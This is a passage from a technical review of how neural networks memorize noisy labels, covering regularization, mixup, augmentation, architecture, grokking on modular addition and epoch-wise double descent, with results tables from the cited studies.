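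A flat curve for random labels does not prove that a regularizer blocks memorization, because each run has a fixed length. Suppose that a network needs 12 epochs to fit real labels and 36 to fit random ones, and that training lasts 40 epochs. A regularizer that halves the speed of all training raises these times to 24 and 72 epochs. The network still fits the real labels before training ends but not the random ones, so the curve looks flat even though the regularizer slows both equally.

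The loss curves make it unlikely that at least some regularizers simply slow all training by a constant factor. If they all did, the regularizer that slowed the fitting of random labels most would also slow the fitting of real labels most, but Arpit and colleagues found that the ranking differed between the two kinds of labels. They conclude that regularizers delay memorization by limiting its speed. They again trained separate networks on real and random labels, so the experiment doesn't show the order in which a single network fits correct and wrong labels.

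### Whether regularization prevents memorization

A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had concluded that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling error on new data. The table shows their ImageNet results for an Inception network, in percent.

| Labels | Data augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
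| True | yes | yes | yes | 92.18 | 77.84 |
| True | yes | no | no | 92.33 | 72.95 |
| True | no | no | yes | 90.60 | 67.18 |
| True | no | no | no | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Random | no | yes | yes | 91.18 | 0.09 |
| Random | no | no | yes | 87.81 | 0.12 |
| Random | no | no | no | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Without any regularization, the network still classified 59.8% of new images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing, so regularization isn't necessary for generalization. It isn't sufficient either, because the network fitted 91% of the random labels even with dropout and weight decay. With weight decay alone, it fitted almost as many random labels as true ones.

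Even so, about 95,000 more random labels went unfitted with weight decay than without regularization. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception network and the fully connected networks still fitted all random labels with weight decay, but the small AlexNet failed to converge. Arpit and colleagues used a network closely related to that AlexNet, so the choice of network may explain part of the apparent conflict.

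Both studies found that networks can fit random labels and that they generalize on real labels without regularization. Zhang and colleagues switched the usual regularizers on or off and checked whether the network could still fit random labels. Arpit and colleagues increased the regularization strength until the network could no longer fit them, then checked how much performance on real data suffered. A regularizer at its usual strength may therefore leave memorization possible, while a much stronger one suppresses it throughout training.

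### Why augmentation makes a wrong label costlier to fit

Data augmentation shows the network a new variation of each training image in every epoch and keeps the label. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border to the 32×32 image, cuts out a random 32×32 window, and mirrors the result half the time. The window has 9×9 possible positions, so each image has 162 versions, including the mirrored ones.

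If the label is right, the extra versions add little difficulty, since a network that recognizes cats by shared features will recognize most of them anyway. If a cat is labeled "dog", the network has to find something that is present in all 162 versions and sets this cat apart from the other cats. A few unusual pixels in one corner are no longer enough, because other crops move or remove them.

Mixup goes further and blends pairs of images. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced it (this is a different Zhang from the one behind the random-label experiments). For two training examples $i$ and $j$, the network sees

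$$x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \text{label} = \lambda \tilde y_i + (1-\lambda)\tilde y_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random weight between 0 and 1. If an equal blend combines a cat labeled "dog" with a truck, the target is half "dog" and half "truck". To fit the wrong half by memorization, the network has to recognize this particular cat underneath a truck, and in the next epoch underneath a frog. Each image enters two blends per epoch, so over 200 epochs the network sees the cat in about 400 different combinations.

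A parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly mixup blends the images. At $\alpha = 1$, all values of the mixing weight $\lambda$ are equally likely, and some blends are almost identical to an original image. At $\alpha = 32$, $\lambda$ has a standard deviation of only 0.06 around one half, so the network rarely trains on an image close to an original. For this reason, the mixup study predicted that a larger $\alpha$ would make memorization harder.

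Mixing clean with mislabeled examples may also help directly. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019) describes the loss on such blends as more representative, and explains that the benefit shrinks as noise grows because more pairs contain two mislabeled images. Such pairs make up 4% of the total when 20% of the labels are wrong, 25% when half are, and 64% when 80% are.

### Memorized fractions with dropout and mixup

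To test this, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues replaced 20, 50 or 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained an 18-layer ResNet for 200 epochs. The table lists one strength of each method, with the share of labels the network fitted at the end of training and its test accuracy.

| Noise rate | Training | Untouched labels fitted | Replaced labels fitted | Peak test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
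|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Plain | 99.95% | 99.7% | 87.3% | 83.4% |
| 20% | Dropout | 94.7% | 16.5% | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 20% | Mixup | 97.7% | 13.7% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| 20% | Mixup and dropout | 98.1% | 15.0% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 50% | Plain | 99.7% | 99.4% | 81.2% | 55.4% |
| 50% | Dropout | 87.3% | 13.0% | 85.9% | 84.5% |
| 50% | Mixup | 94.2% | 14.3% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| 50% | Mixup and dropout | 92.4% | 12.1% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
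| 80% | Plain | 99.4% | 99.2% | 63.5% | 26.1% |
| 80% | Dropout | 70.2% | 13.6% | 69.1% | 64.9% |
| 80% | Mixup | 81.1% | 14.6% | 74.7% | 69.1% |
| 80% | Mixup and dropout | 80.3% | 12.3% | 76.0% | 75.2% |

Plain training fitted nearly every replaced label, while training with dropout and mixup fitted only 12 to 17% of them. The true memorized fraction $M$ in the dropout and mixup runs was probably lower, because a tenth of the replacement labels were probably correct by chance. The final accuracies of the plain runs are consistent with this. They are close to 82, 55 and 28%, the shares of labels that would be correct if replacements were drawn from all ten classes. If the network fitted the labels that were correct by chance as often as the untouched ones, $M$ was only about 3 to 8%.

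As with SAM, the higher peak in test accuracy suggests that mixup does more than delay all training. At 50% noise, mixup raised the peak by 7.5 points. Its general benefit explains only a small part of this, since it raised test accuracy by 1.4 points for the same network on correct labels. On correct labels, networks with and without mixup also reached their best test error at about the same speed. Mixup therefore seems to hold back the fitting of wrong labels much more than that of correct ones, which widens the gap between the two.

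Dropout also raised the peak, but it left more of the clean examples unfitted. At 80% label noise, the network with dropout fitted only 70% of the clean examples.

The table also shows that mixup did not stop memorization completely. At 80% noise, test accuracy fell 5.6 points from its peak with mixup alone, but less than one point with mixup and dropout. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) gives a reason to expect worse generalization in longer runs. A blend of two images can resemble a third class, as when a 3 laid over a 6 looks like an 8, so mixup creates label errors even in a clean dataset. The network should benefit from the larger training set at first, then generalize worse as it fits those errors.

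### Thousands of epochs to fit random labels

Experiments with entirely random labels show most clearly how long augmentation can delay memorization. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random crops, flips, color changes, grayscale conversion and mixup. The training loss did not improve for about 3,000 epochs. It then fell quickly, and the network eventually fit the random label of every original image. In Attri and Guth's experiments without these augmentations, 36 epochs were enough to fit the random labels.

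Anagnostidis and colleagues made a fixed number of augmented copies of each image and gave every copy its own random label. The labels became harder to fit as the number of copies grew, and beyond some number the network could not fit them within 980,000 updates. So in practice a network cannot memorize every version of every image.

With ordinary augmentation, the network can get around this because all versions of an image have the same label. It can learn to treat the versions alike and then needs to store only one label per image. In the experiments, the internal features of two versions of an image did become more similar relative to those of different images. On this account, augmentation only delays memorization until the network has learned to ignore the variations. The delay may be shorter in a partly mislabeled dataset, where the clean examples already train the network to ignore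 them.

Different augmentations have very different effects. *A Study on the Impact of Data Augmentation* (2022) trained ResNet-18 on MNIST with 20, 50 and 90% uniform noise. The lowest accuracy listed for each augmentation, presumably the final accuracy at 90% noise, was 85.4% with random crops, 28.0% with horizontal shifts and 20.7% with mirroring. Mirroring yields only two versions of each digit, so the network has little extra to memorize. But the number of versions can't be the whole explanation, because horizontal shifts produce many and helped only slightly more. Random crops combined with AutoAugment, a set of stronger image changes that an algorithm selected, gave 94.6%.

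Strong augmentation early in training can also hurt. *Augmentation Strategies for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) found it best to start with only crops and flips and add stronger augmentation later. According to the paper, strong augmentation in the first epochs disrupts the network's tendency to fit correct labels before wrong ones.

### Architectures that suit the true labels or the errors

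Architecture, meaning how a network's units connect, affects which patterns it learns easily. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, turned this into a definition. (This Li is not the one behind the learning-rate experiments.) Suppose that a function $f$, such as the rule that assigns true classes, consists of steps $f_1, f_2, \dots$, and that a network has a module for each step. The alignment between network and function is

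$$\max_j \, m_j,$$

where $m_j$ is the number of training examples that module $j$ needs to learn step $f_j$ to a given precision with a given reliability. A smaller number means a better match, and the hardest step determines it.

For example, one task is to find the largest number of links that any node in a graph has. A graph network that first adds up contributions from each node's neighbors and then takes the maximum over all nodes has both steps built in. It only has to learn that every neighbor counts as one, so it needs few examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues hypothesized that a network learns better features from noisy data if its architecture matches the true function, and worse ones if its architecture matches the errors.

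They tested this on graphs where the correct label was the largest feature value of any node and the wrong label was the largest number of links at any node. At high noise rates, all three kinds of graph network they tried had large test errors, including the two that matched the true function. They then trained a linear probe, which is a simple linear model, on each network's internal features using a few clean labels. The probe cut the error by factors of about 10 and 1,000 for the two networks that matched the true function, but hardly at all for the one that matched the wrong labels.

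For images, they colored one pixel near the top left corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph pink and used its position as the true label. Both a fully connected and a convolutional network can learn this rule perfectly, but the fully connected network needs far fewer examples. The wrong labels named the object in the photograph, a pattern that convolutional networks learn well. The table shows test accuracy after ordinary training. Random guessing would give 10%.

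| Labels that name the object | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 68.1% |
| 75% | 60.2% | 27.0% |
| 90% | 31.1% | 13.2% |

Earlier experiments suggest that a network first learns the most common label among similar images, and these results suggest that the architecture affects which images count as similar. At 75% noise, about 33% of the images with the pixel in position 4 have the label "4" and about 7.5% have each other label, so the true label is still the most common. However, about 78% of all cat photographs have the label "cat", which is wrong in this task. A network would therefore learn the true labels first if it grouped images by the pixel, and the errors first if it grouped them by the object.

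Li, Zhang and colleagues did not measure the order of fitting, but their results with DivideMix give indirect evidence about it. This training method treats examples with unreliable labels as unlabeled, and it assumes that networks fit clean labels first. At 50% noise, it raised the convolutional network's test accuracy by 32 points to 99.8%, although Li, Zhang and colleagues write that it barely helps convolutional networks here. At 75% noise, the convolutional network reached only 10.5% with DivideMix. It therefore probably favored the pixel rule at first when half of the labels were wrong, and the objects when three quarters were wrong. DivideMix also failed with the fully connected network at 75% noise, but less badly, reaching 45.6%.

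Architecture had a different effect on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with uniform label noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues drew replacement labels from all ten classes and trained each network until it fitted nearly all the given labels.

| Noise rate | Labels still correct | Fully connected, 4 layers | Convolutional, 9 layers | ResNet, 18 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 51.8% | 80.9% | 84.4% |
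| 50% | 55% | 41.0% | 55.7% | 58.5% |
| 80% | 28% | 32.5% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
| 90% | 19% | 25.6% | 17.1% | 17.2% |

None of the three architectures prevented the network from fitting the wrong labels. The test accuracy of the two convolutional networks ended close to the share of correct labels, as in the MNIST runs. The fully connected network did much worse than the convolutional networks at low noise, because it is poor at recognizing photographs. It did slightly better than them at 80 and 90% noise, possibly because its predictions on new images depend less on individual training examples.

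### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others, instead of scanning the image with small filters. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) compared a vision transformer with a small convolutional network and ResNet-18, training each on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, half of them mislabeled.

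They followed memorization through the gradients of individual examples with respect to the last layer. Their measure is the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which these gradients spread. If the share of the total variation along direction $k$ is $p_k$, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

The effective rank is 1 if all the variation is along one direction and 10 if it spreads evenly over ten. Examples that the network learns through a shared pattern tend to change its weights in similar directions, while each wrong label changes them in its own direction. The effective rank should therefore rise when the network starts to fit individual wrong labels and fall once it has fitted them.

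All three architectures showed this rise and fall. In a ResNet-18 run, the peak came at epoch 40, and the rise began before test accuracy fell. Another test with ResNet-18 supports the interpretation that the rise reflects memorization. Bathula and Joshi calculated how much the effective rank would change if they left out a single example. The median change was about 0.07 for mislabeled examples that the network had memorized and nearly zero for clean examples, including those with the highest losses, so difficult clean images don't explain the rise.

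The result suggests that transformers also move from shared patterns to individual labels. The timing is less certain than for the convolutional networks, because whether the effective rank rose before test accuracy fell depended more on the chosen thresholds. The measure is also indirect, and a similar rise and fall doesn't mean the architectures memorized equally fast.

*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compared two transformers with a ResNet using memorization scores, which are computed by leaving examples out of training. On CIFAR-100, the transformers' scores had nearly the same distribution as the ResNet's, and each model had a small group of highly memorized images. On CIFAR-10, the transformers' scores were slightly lower. This is weak evidence that their architecture resists memorization, because the difference may come from their earlier training on other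 images.

### Width and depth

A network can be too narrow to memorize its training set, but the limit is low because the required width grew much more slowly than the dataset in Attri and Guth's 2026 runs. Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that adding units stopped speeding up training at a smaller network size for real images than for datasets with noise. Narrowing a network should therefore slow memorization more than it slows the learning of real patterns, and prevent memorization once the network is too small.

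Restricting width is not necessarily a good defense, however. In another experiment by Arpit and colleagues, fully connected networks on MNIST needed more units to reach their best validation accuracy when the training set contained noise. With clean data, 4,096 units per layer were nearly enough. They suggest that a larger network can fit the noise in a way that interferes less with what it has learned from real examples. On CIFAR-10 they saw the same trend with noise images but no relation between width and validation accuracy with random labels, so extra width does not always help.

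Depth matters even less to whether a network can memorize labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ input values each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, cropped to 28×28 pixels with three colors, this comes to 102,352 weights. The networks in their experiments had more than ten times as many.

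The proof only shows that suitable weights exist, but training on random labels found such weights, or came close, with both one and three hidden layers. These runs don't show whether depth changes the order of fitting, because they included no clean examples for comparison.

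## Tasks and settings where wrong labels are fitted first

Digits or photographs that look alike usually have the same correct label, so a network can find that label by learning the most common one among similar inputs. In some arithmetic tasks, similar inputs don't usually share a correct label, and *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports that networks trained on these tasks fit wrong labels sooner than correct ones. The paper reports the same order on MNIST, but there the effect disappears after a correction for chance.

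### Modular addition

In modular addition, sums wrap around to 0 at a fixed value $P$. With $P = 113$, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 50 gives 37. The network receives two numbers and picks the answer from 113 classes. There are only $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs, and experimenters train on some and test on the rest.

The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it isn't told that 6 comes after 5. Two questions are similar only if they share a number, as 3 + 5 and 3 + 6 do. But two questions that share a number in the same position never have the same correct answer, because changing the other number always changes the sum. Over the whole table, the questions that start with 3 have each of the 113 answers exactly once, so learning the most common answer for each number does not help.

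Networks that learn the rule do it with periodic weights. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, show that a network with $N$ hidden units can give answer $c$ to the question $a + b$ a score of approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f_k}{P}(a+b-c)\right),$$

where $f_k$ is the frequency of unit $k$. For the correct answer, every cosine is 1. For any other answer, the cosines nearly cancel if the units have many different frequencies. One unit is not enough. With a frequency of 1, it scores an answer that is off by one at 0.998.

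This arrangement develops slowly. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, analyze the start of training, when all weights are small. Because each number occurs equally often with every answer, the largest terms of the gradient cancel. Each unit has three groups of weights, for the first number, the second number and the answer. Under the remaining terms, each group grows at any given frequency in proportion to the product of the other two. Growth is therefore a hundred times slower when all three groups have a strength of 0.01 than when they have a strength of 0.1.

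Networks can memorize the training questions long before they learn to answer new ones. Test accuracy then stays low while training accuracy is near 100%, and may rise much later. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking" and first reported it in 2022, on small algorithmic datasets.

### Wrong answers fitted slightly sooner

The experiments in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* used half of the 12,769 questions for training and replaced a share of the answers, each with one of the 112 wrong ones. The networks had one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 units. Training ran for 200,000 epochs, each a single update on the full training set.

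With Adam, AdamW and Muon, the memorized fraction $M$ rose before $A$, the accuracy on clean examples, both in networks too small to fit every label and in larger ones. The lead was modest, but larger at lower noise rates. The study reports the same order for SGD, but its plots show those runs only every 2,000 epochs, which is coarse for a claim about the start of training.

Wang and colleagues found the same order when they measured the loss. They trained a network with 2,000 hidden units on 80% of the questions, and over the first 100 epochs the loss fell faster on mislabeled examples at almost every noise rate. The two studies share two authors, so this isn't an independent replication.

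Early in these runs, the network has not yet learned to add, so it mostly memorizes the correct answers to clean training questions as well as the wrong ones. The experiments therefore compare how fast it memorizes each kind. On photographs, by contrast, the network fits clean examples faster because it has learned something that also works on new images.

### Two gradient arguments

To explain the lead, the study compares how fast the loss falls in the two groups. Let $G_{\mathcal C}$ and $G_{\mathcal W}$ be the sums of the loss gradients over the clean and the mislabeled examples. A full-batch update moves the weights against $G_{\mathcal C} + G_{\mathcal W}$, so the loss per example initially falls at rates proportional to

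$$s_{\mathcal C} = \frac{G_{\mathcal C}\cdot(G_{\mathcal C}+G_{\mathcal W})}{|\mathcal C|}, \qquad s_{\mathcal W} = \frac{G_{\mathcal W}\cdot(G_{\mathcal C}+G_{\mathcal W})}{|\mathcal W|}.$$

At the start of training, the measured product $G_{\mathcal C}\cdot G_{\mathcal W}$ was negative, so the groups partly opposed each other, but both rates were still positive. The study argues that $s_{\mathcal W}$ is larger because there are fewer mislabeled examples, so each one gets a stronger push.

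A difference in group size alone cannot cause mislabeled examples to be fitted first. Suppose there are 950 clean and 50 mislabeled examples whose gradients all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Then $|G_{\mathcal C}|^2$ is 950 and $|G_{\mathcal W}|^2$ is 50, and the rate per example is 1 for both groups. If the product $G_{\mathcal C}\cdot G_{\mathcal W}$ is $-20$, the rate falls to 0.98 for the clean examples and 0.60 for the mislabeled ones, so a conflict between the groups slows the smaller one more. For the mislabeled examples to be fitted first, their gradients have to reinforce each other more than those of the clean examples do, relative to the size of each group.

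Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, reach the opposite prediction with similar algebra. (This is a different group from the one behind the 2020 ResNet-34 curves.) They start from the gradient as the difference between prediction and label, multiplied by the effect of the weights on the score, and prove for very wide networks with one hidden layer that this effect is similar for similar inputs. With two classes, the difference has opposite signs for the two labels. Two pictures of a 7 therefore push the weights in similar directions if their labels agree, and in roughly opposite directions if one label is wrong. Within a class, at noise rate $\delta$, this gives

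$$G_{\mathcal W} = -r\,G_{\mathcal C}, \qquad r = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Inserting this into the formula for $s_{\mathcal W}$ makes the numerator negative as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. The loss on mislabeled examples therefore rises at first, as fast per example as the loss on clean examples falls. The update is the same as on a dataset without errors, except that the learning rate is multiplied by $1-2r$, which is 0.2 at 40% noise.

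Their measurements agree with this. They trained a fully connected network to tell 7s from 9s in MNIST with 40% of the labels wrong. The ratio of $|G_{\mathcal C}|$ to $|G_{\mathcal W}|$ started near 1.5, as predicted, and fell to about 1 by the time test accuracy peaked. Until then, the network's error measured against the wrong labels rose from 50% towards 100%, which means it was increasingly predicting the true classes. They saw the same pattern with all ten classes, using a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The argument assumes that the two groups keep pushing in exactly opposite directions throughout the early stage. This is reasonable for very wide networks but only approximate for others.

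The two arguments therefore differ in the sign of $s_{\mathcal W}$, which depends on whether similar inputs share a label, as they do for 7s but not for sums.

### Why a wrong answer gets more support than a correct one

Suppose the question 3 + 5 is wrongly labeled 20. The correctly labeled questions 3 + 17 and 15 + 5 also have the answer 20. Each shares a number with 3 + 5, so training on them slightly raises the score of 20 for 3 + 5. The score of the correct label, 8, isn't raised in this way, because no other correctly labeled question with 3 first or 5 second has the answer 8.

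Wang and colleagues count these matches for a training set that contains every question, with replacement labels drawn from all $P$ answers. At noise rate $\alpha$, the average number of other examples that share both a number and the given label is

$$2\alpha\left(1-\tfrac1P\right) \text{ for a clean example,} \qquad 2\left(1-\tfrac1P\right) \text{ for a mislabeled one.}$$

With $P = 113$ and 10% noise, this is about 0.2 for clean examples and 2.0 for mislabeled ones. The difference shrinks from 1.9 at 5% noise to 0.4 at 80%, which is consistent with wrong labels having a larger lead at lower noise rates. The count also implies that networks should at first fit completely random answers faster than correct ones, whereas they fit random labels on photographs more slowly.

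The count is reversed for photographs. In a group of 100 similar cat photographs, with 64 labeled "cat" and 4 labeled as each of the nine other classes, a correctly labeled photograph shares its label with 63 others and a mislabeled one with 3.

The count is probably only part of the explanation. It leaves out the opposing effects of examples with different labels, and it applies only while the weights are small. At 10% noise, most of a mislabeled example's matches are clean examples, which by itself would make $G_{\mathcal C}\cdot G_{\mathcal W}$ positive, but the measured product was negative. The omitted terms may account for the difference in sign.

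### The reversal on MNIST

To test whether this order is specific to arithmetic tasks, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* also trained a network with two hidden layers on mislabeled MNIST digits, again using the full training set for every update. After one epoch at 5% noise, the network predicted the given label for 10.87% of the mislabeled digits and 2.86% of the clean ones. The paper interprets this to mean that the network fits the wrong labels faster at first.

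A network that knows nothing about which digits are mislabeled would produce almost the same numbers. If it classifies 2.86% of digits correctly, it gives 97.14% of them a wrong class. A mislabeled digit's given label is one of the nine wrong classes, so the prediction matches it one time in nine:

$$\frac{1 - 0.0286}{9} = 10.8\%.$$

The last column of the table repeats this arithmetic for all four reported results.

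| Noise rate | Epoch | Accuracy on clean digits | Wrong labels matched, reported | Wrong labels matched, expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.79% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 5.97% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.79% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.77% |

The calculation assumes that the network recognizes mislabeled and clean digits equally well, as it would if it hadn't memorized anything. It also assumes that the wrong labels come uniformly from the nine other classes, as the wrong answers did in the arithmetic experiments. The network's mistakes don't have to be spread evenly, because a uniformly drawn wrong label is equally likely to match any of them. If the replacement labels had come from all ten classes, the expected share would be 10% in every row, which doesn't fit the results for epoch 2.

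The reported and expected values differ by at most half a percentage point. The standard error for 3,000 mislabeled digits (5% of MNIST's 60,000 training images) is about 0.4 points, so a gap of this size is unremarkable. The table therefore contains no evidence that the network had memorized any wrong labels. Accuracy on clean digits after one update is unusually low, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The cause is unclear, but it affects clean and mislabeled digits alike.

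Chance can't explain why wrong labels are fitted first in modular addition. With 112 wrong answers to choose from, a network that ignores the given labels would match a wrong label at most 0.9% of the time, while the networks in the study went on to memorize most or all of the wrong labels.

### When the rule replaces memorized answers

Doshi and colleagues studied what happens later in training. They used $P = 97$, trained on half of the 9,409 questions, and gave 35% of the training questions a random answer. Their network had 500 hidden units that squared their inputs. They trained it for 2,000 full-batch updates with AdamW on the squared error. The table shows how the outcome depended on weight decay. They sorted the runs by the accuracy ranges it lists.

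| Weight decay | Final training accuracy | Final test accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% or more | Near 100% | Memorized |
| 5 | 70 to 90% | Near 100% | Partly memorized |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% | Replaced by the correct answers |
| 20 | Guessing level | Guessing level | Lost, along with the rule |

Doshi and colleagues describe two stages of training with regularization. The network first memorizes the training set and learns the rule, so training and test accuracy are both high. It then stops fitting the wrong labels, and training accuracy falls from 100% to the share of clean examples, here about 65%. Of the three curves, $M$ rises to nearly 100% and then falls, while the true-class fraction $R$ becomes high only at the end. Test accuracy has no early peak, so stopping early would leave a network that can only guess on new questions.

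Weight decay can have this effect because each memorized answer needs its own contribution from the weights, while the rule works for every question. With a weight decay of 20, the network also found the rule, but its weights then kept shrinking until it lost everything it had learned.

The outcome also depends on the rest of the training setup. With the cross-entropy loss, Doshi and colleagues needed much more regularization, and the correct answers replaced the wrong ones only in a narrow range of weight decay. Smaller batches helped the network follow the rule instead of the wrong labels, even without explicit regularization. With very little training data or very many wrong labels, the network memorized everything and never generalized.

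Wang and colleagues found a similar dependence on weight decay with the cross-entropy loss and 10% noise. Without weight decay, their network fitted all the labels and got every test question wrong. With some weight decay, it learned the rule but also fitted the wrong labels. With more, it learned the rule without fitting them, and with too much, it learned nothing. Even when test accuracy is low, the rule can sometimes be recovered from inside the network.

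These experiments show that memorization can come before generalization, but not that the network fits wrong labels before clean ones. Doshi and colleagues plotted a single training accuracy over time, and a value of 100% means the network has fitted both. They also trained a fully connected network on mislabeled MNIST digits, and enough weight decay again made it ignore the wrong labels. That result concerns the end of training and doesn't suggest that the network memorizes digits first.

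### What a real reversal requires

In the cases where wrong labels really are fitted first, mislabeled examples get more support from similar training examples than correctly labeled ones do. This can happen because the correct labels of similar inputs all differ, as in modular addition, where wrong labels are only slightly ahead. It can also happen because wrong labels outnumber correct ones among similar inputs, as with pair-flip noise above 50% or human errors concentrated on certain kinds of images. The network then learns the errors as a pattern, so wrong labels should be far ahead. A small learning rate can also make a network learn an easily memorized pattern first, but the experiments that showed this used only correct labels.

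Full-batch training is not enough to make a network fit wrong labels first, because the MNIST network in the table shows no memorization under it. Whether it is necessary is less clear. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* argues that small batches should weaken or remove the lead, since each batch contains different mislabeled examples and pushes the weights in a different direction, but it includes no small-batch runs. The matches that Wang and colleagues count don't depend on the batch size. A random batch contains fewer of them, but the average push over many batches is the same as that of the full training set, at least when the learning rate is small. If the lead disappeared in small batches at a low learning rate, the count would be missing something important. Plotting $A$ and $M$ separately for modular addition at several batch sizes would show whether the lead depends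 on batch size.

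## Test error over training time and epoch-wise double descent

In the image experiments that ran for 100 or 200 epochs, test accuracy peaked early and then fell as the network memorized wrong labels. Longer runs and larger networks sometimes end differently. Studies of this question usually plot test error, the share of new examples a network gets wrong, so an early peak in accuracy appears as an early minimum in error.

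### Four shapes

The table shows four courses that test error can take under label noise, with invented numbers.

| Shape | Test error, epoch 10 | Epoch 200 | Epoch 4,000 | Wrong labels memorized by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 45% | 35% | 32% | 5% |
| Fall, then rise | 15% | 30% | 32% | 95% |
| Fall, rise, fall | 15% | 30% | 17% | 100% |
| No lasting harm | 15% | 13% | 13% | 100% |

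A steady fall in test error is typical of a network too small to memorize much. When test error falls, rises and falls again, the pattern is called epoch-wise double descent. At epoch 200, it looks the same as a lasting rise. The later fall may end above the early minimum, as it does here, or below it. Benign overfitting is when a network fits every label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts new examples well.

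### Larger networks and more noise

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues first reported epoch-wise double descent in deep networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 4,000 epochs, using Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.0001 with random crops and flips. They also trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 500,000 updates, or about 1,280 epochs. When they added label noise, they always replaced the correct label with a wrong one.

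To vary the size of ResNet-18, they changed the number of filters in every layer. At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, the shape of the curve depended on size:

- Small networks never came close to fitting all the labels, and their test error fell throughout.
- Medium-sized networks only just managed to fit the labels by the end, and their test error fell and then rose.
- Large networks had a test error that fell, rose until the training error was near zero, and then fell again.

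*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports a similar size limit for convolutional networks at 20% noise. Epoch-wise double descent appeared only in networks above a certain width, and the test error of narrower ones did not come down within 4,000 epochs.

Nakkiran and colleagues found epoch-wise double descent on both datasets at 10 and 20% label noise, and test error peaked higher with more noise. Without added noise, they did not find it in any setting they list. At 10% noise, test error sometimes ended below its early minimum, and in those cases stopping early would have produced a worse network.

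To explain these results, they define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with a training error near zero. This number grows with training time. Suppose a network can fit 20,000 examples after 50 epochs, 50,000 after 500 and 200,000 after 4,000. On a training set of 50,000, their hypothesis places the peak in test error around epoch 500. At that point there is essentially only one way for the network to fit all the labels, and fitting the wrong ones badly damages its predictions on other examples. Later, when the network can fit more examples than the training set contains, there are many ways to fit the set, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels with little damage to other predictions.

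### Parts of a problem learned at different speeds

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, attribute the later fall in test error to a model learning different parts of a problem at different speeds, rather than to its capacity. On their account, the error from each part falls as the model learns that part and rises as the model fits the noise in it. If these errors reach their minima at different times, their sum can fall, rise and fall again.

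They work this out for linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features and the training numbers contain random errors. Let feature $i$ have variance $\sigma_i^2$ and true weight $\theta_i$, let $s^2$ be the variance of the errors, $n$ the number of examples and $\eta$ the learning rate. Apart from a constant, the test error after $t$ steps is approximately the sum over all features of

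$$\sigma_i^2\theta_i^2\,(1-\eta\sigma_i^2)^{2t} + \frac{s^2}{n}\left(1-(1-\eta\sigma_i^2)^t\right)^2 .$$

The first term is what the model has yet to learn about the feature, and it shrinks over time. The second is the harm from fitting label errors along that feature, and it grows. Both change faster for features with larger variance.

In their example, one feature has $\sigma = 1$ and $\theta = 1.5$, and the other has $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\theta = 10$. Each initially contributes 2.25 to the error, but at a learning rate of 0.05 the model learns the first about 44 times faster. The table shows the formula's results with $s^2/n$ set to 2 for illustration.

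| Step | Error from fast feature | Error from slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 15 | 1.06 | 2.18 | 3.23 |
| 75 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 3.83 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The total rises between steps 15 and 75 because the model fits errors along the fast feature. The test error this adds is permanent, but the total then falls because the model is still learning the slow feature. In this example, the total rises again at the end, when the model fits errors along the slow feature too. If the slow feature gets a learning rate 44 times larger, both curves reach their minimum at step 15, where the total is 2.12, much lower than the best value in the table.

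The formula requires many more examples than features, so this model can never fit all its training data. Its double descent therefore can't come from crossing a capacity threshold.

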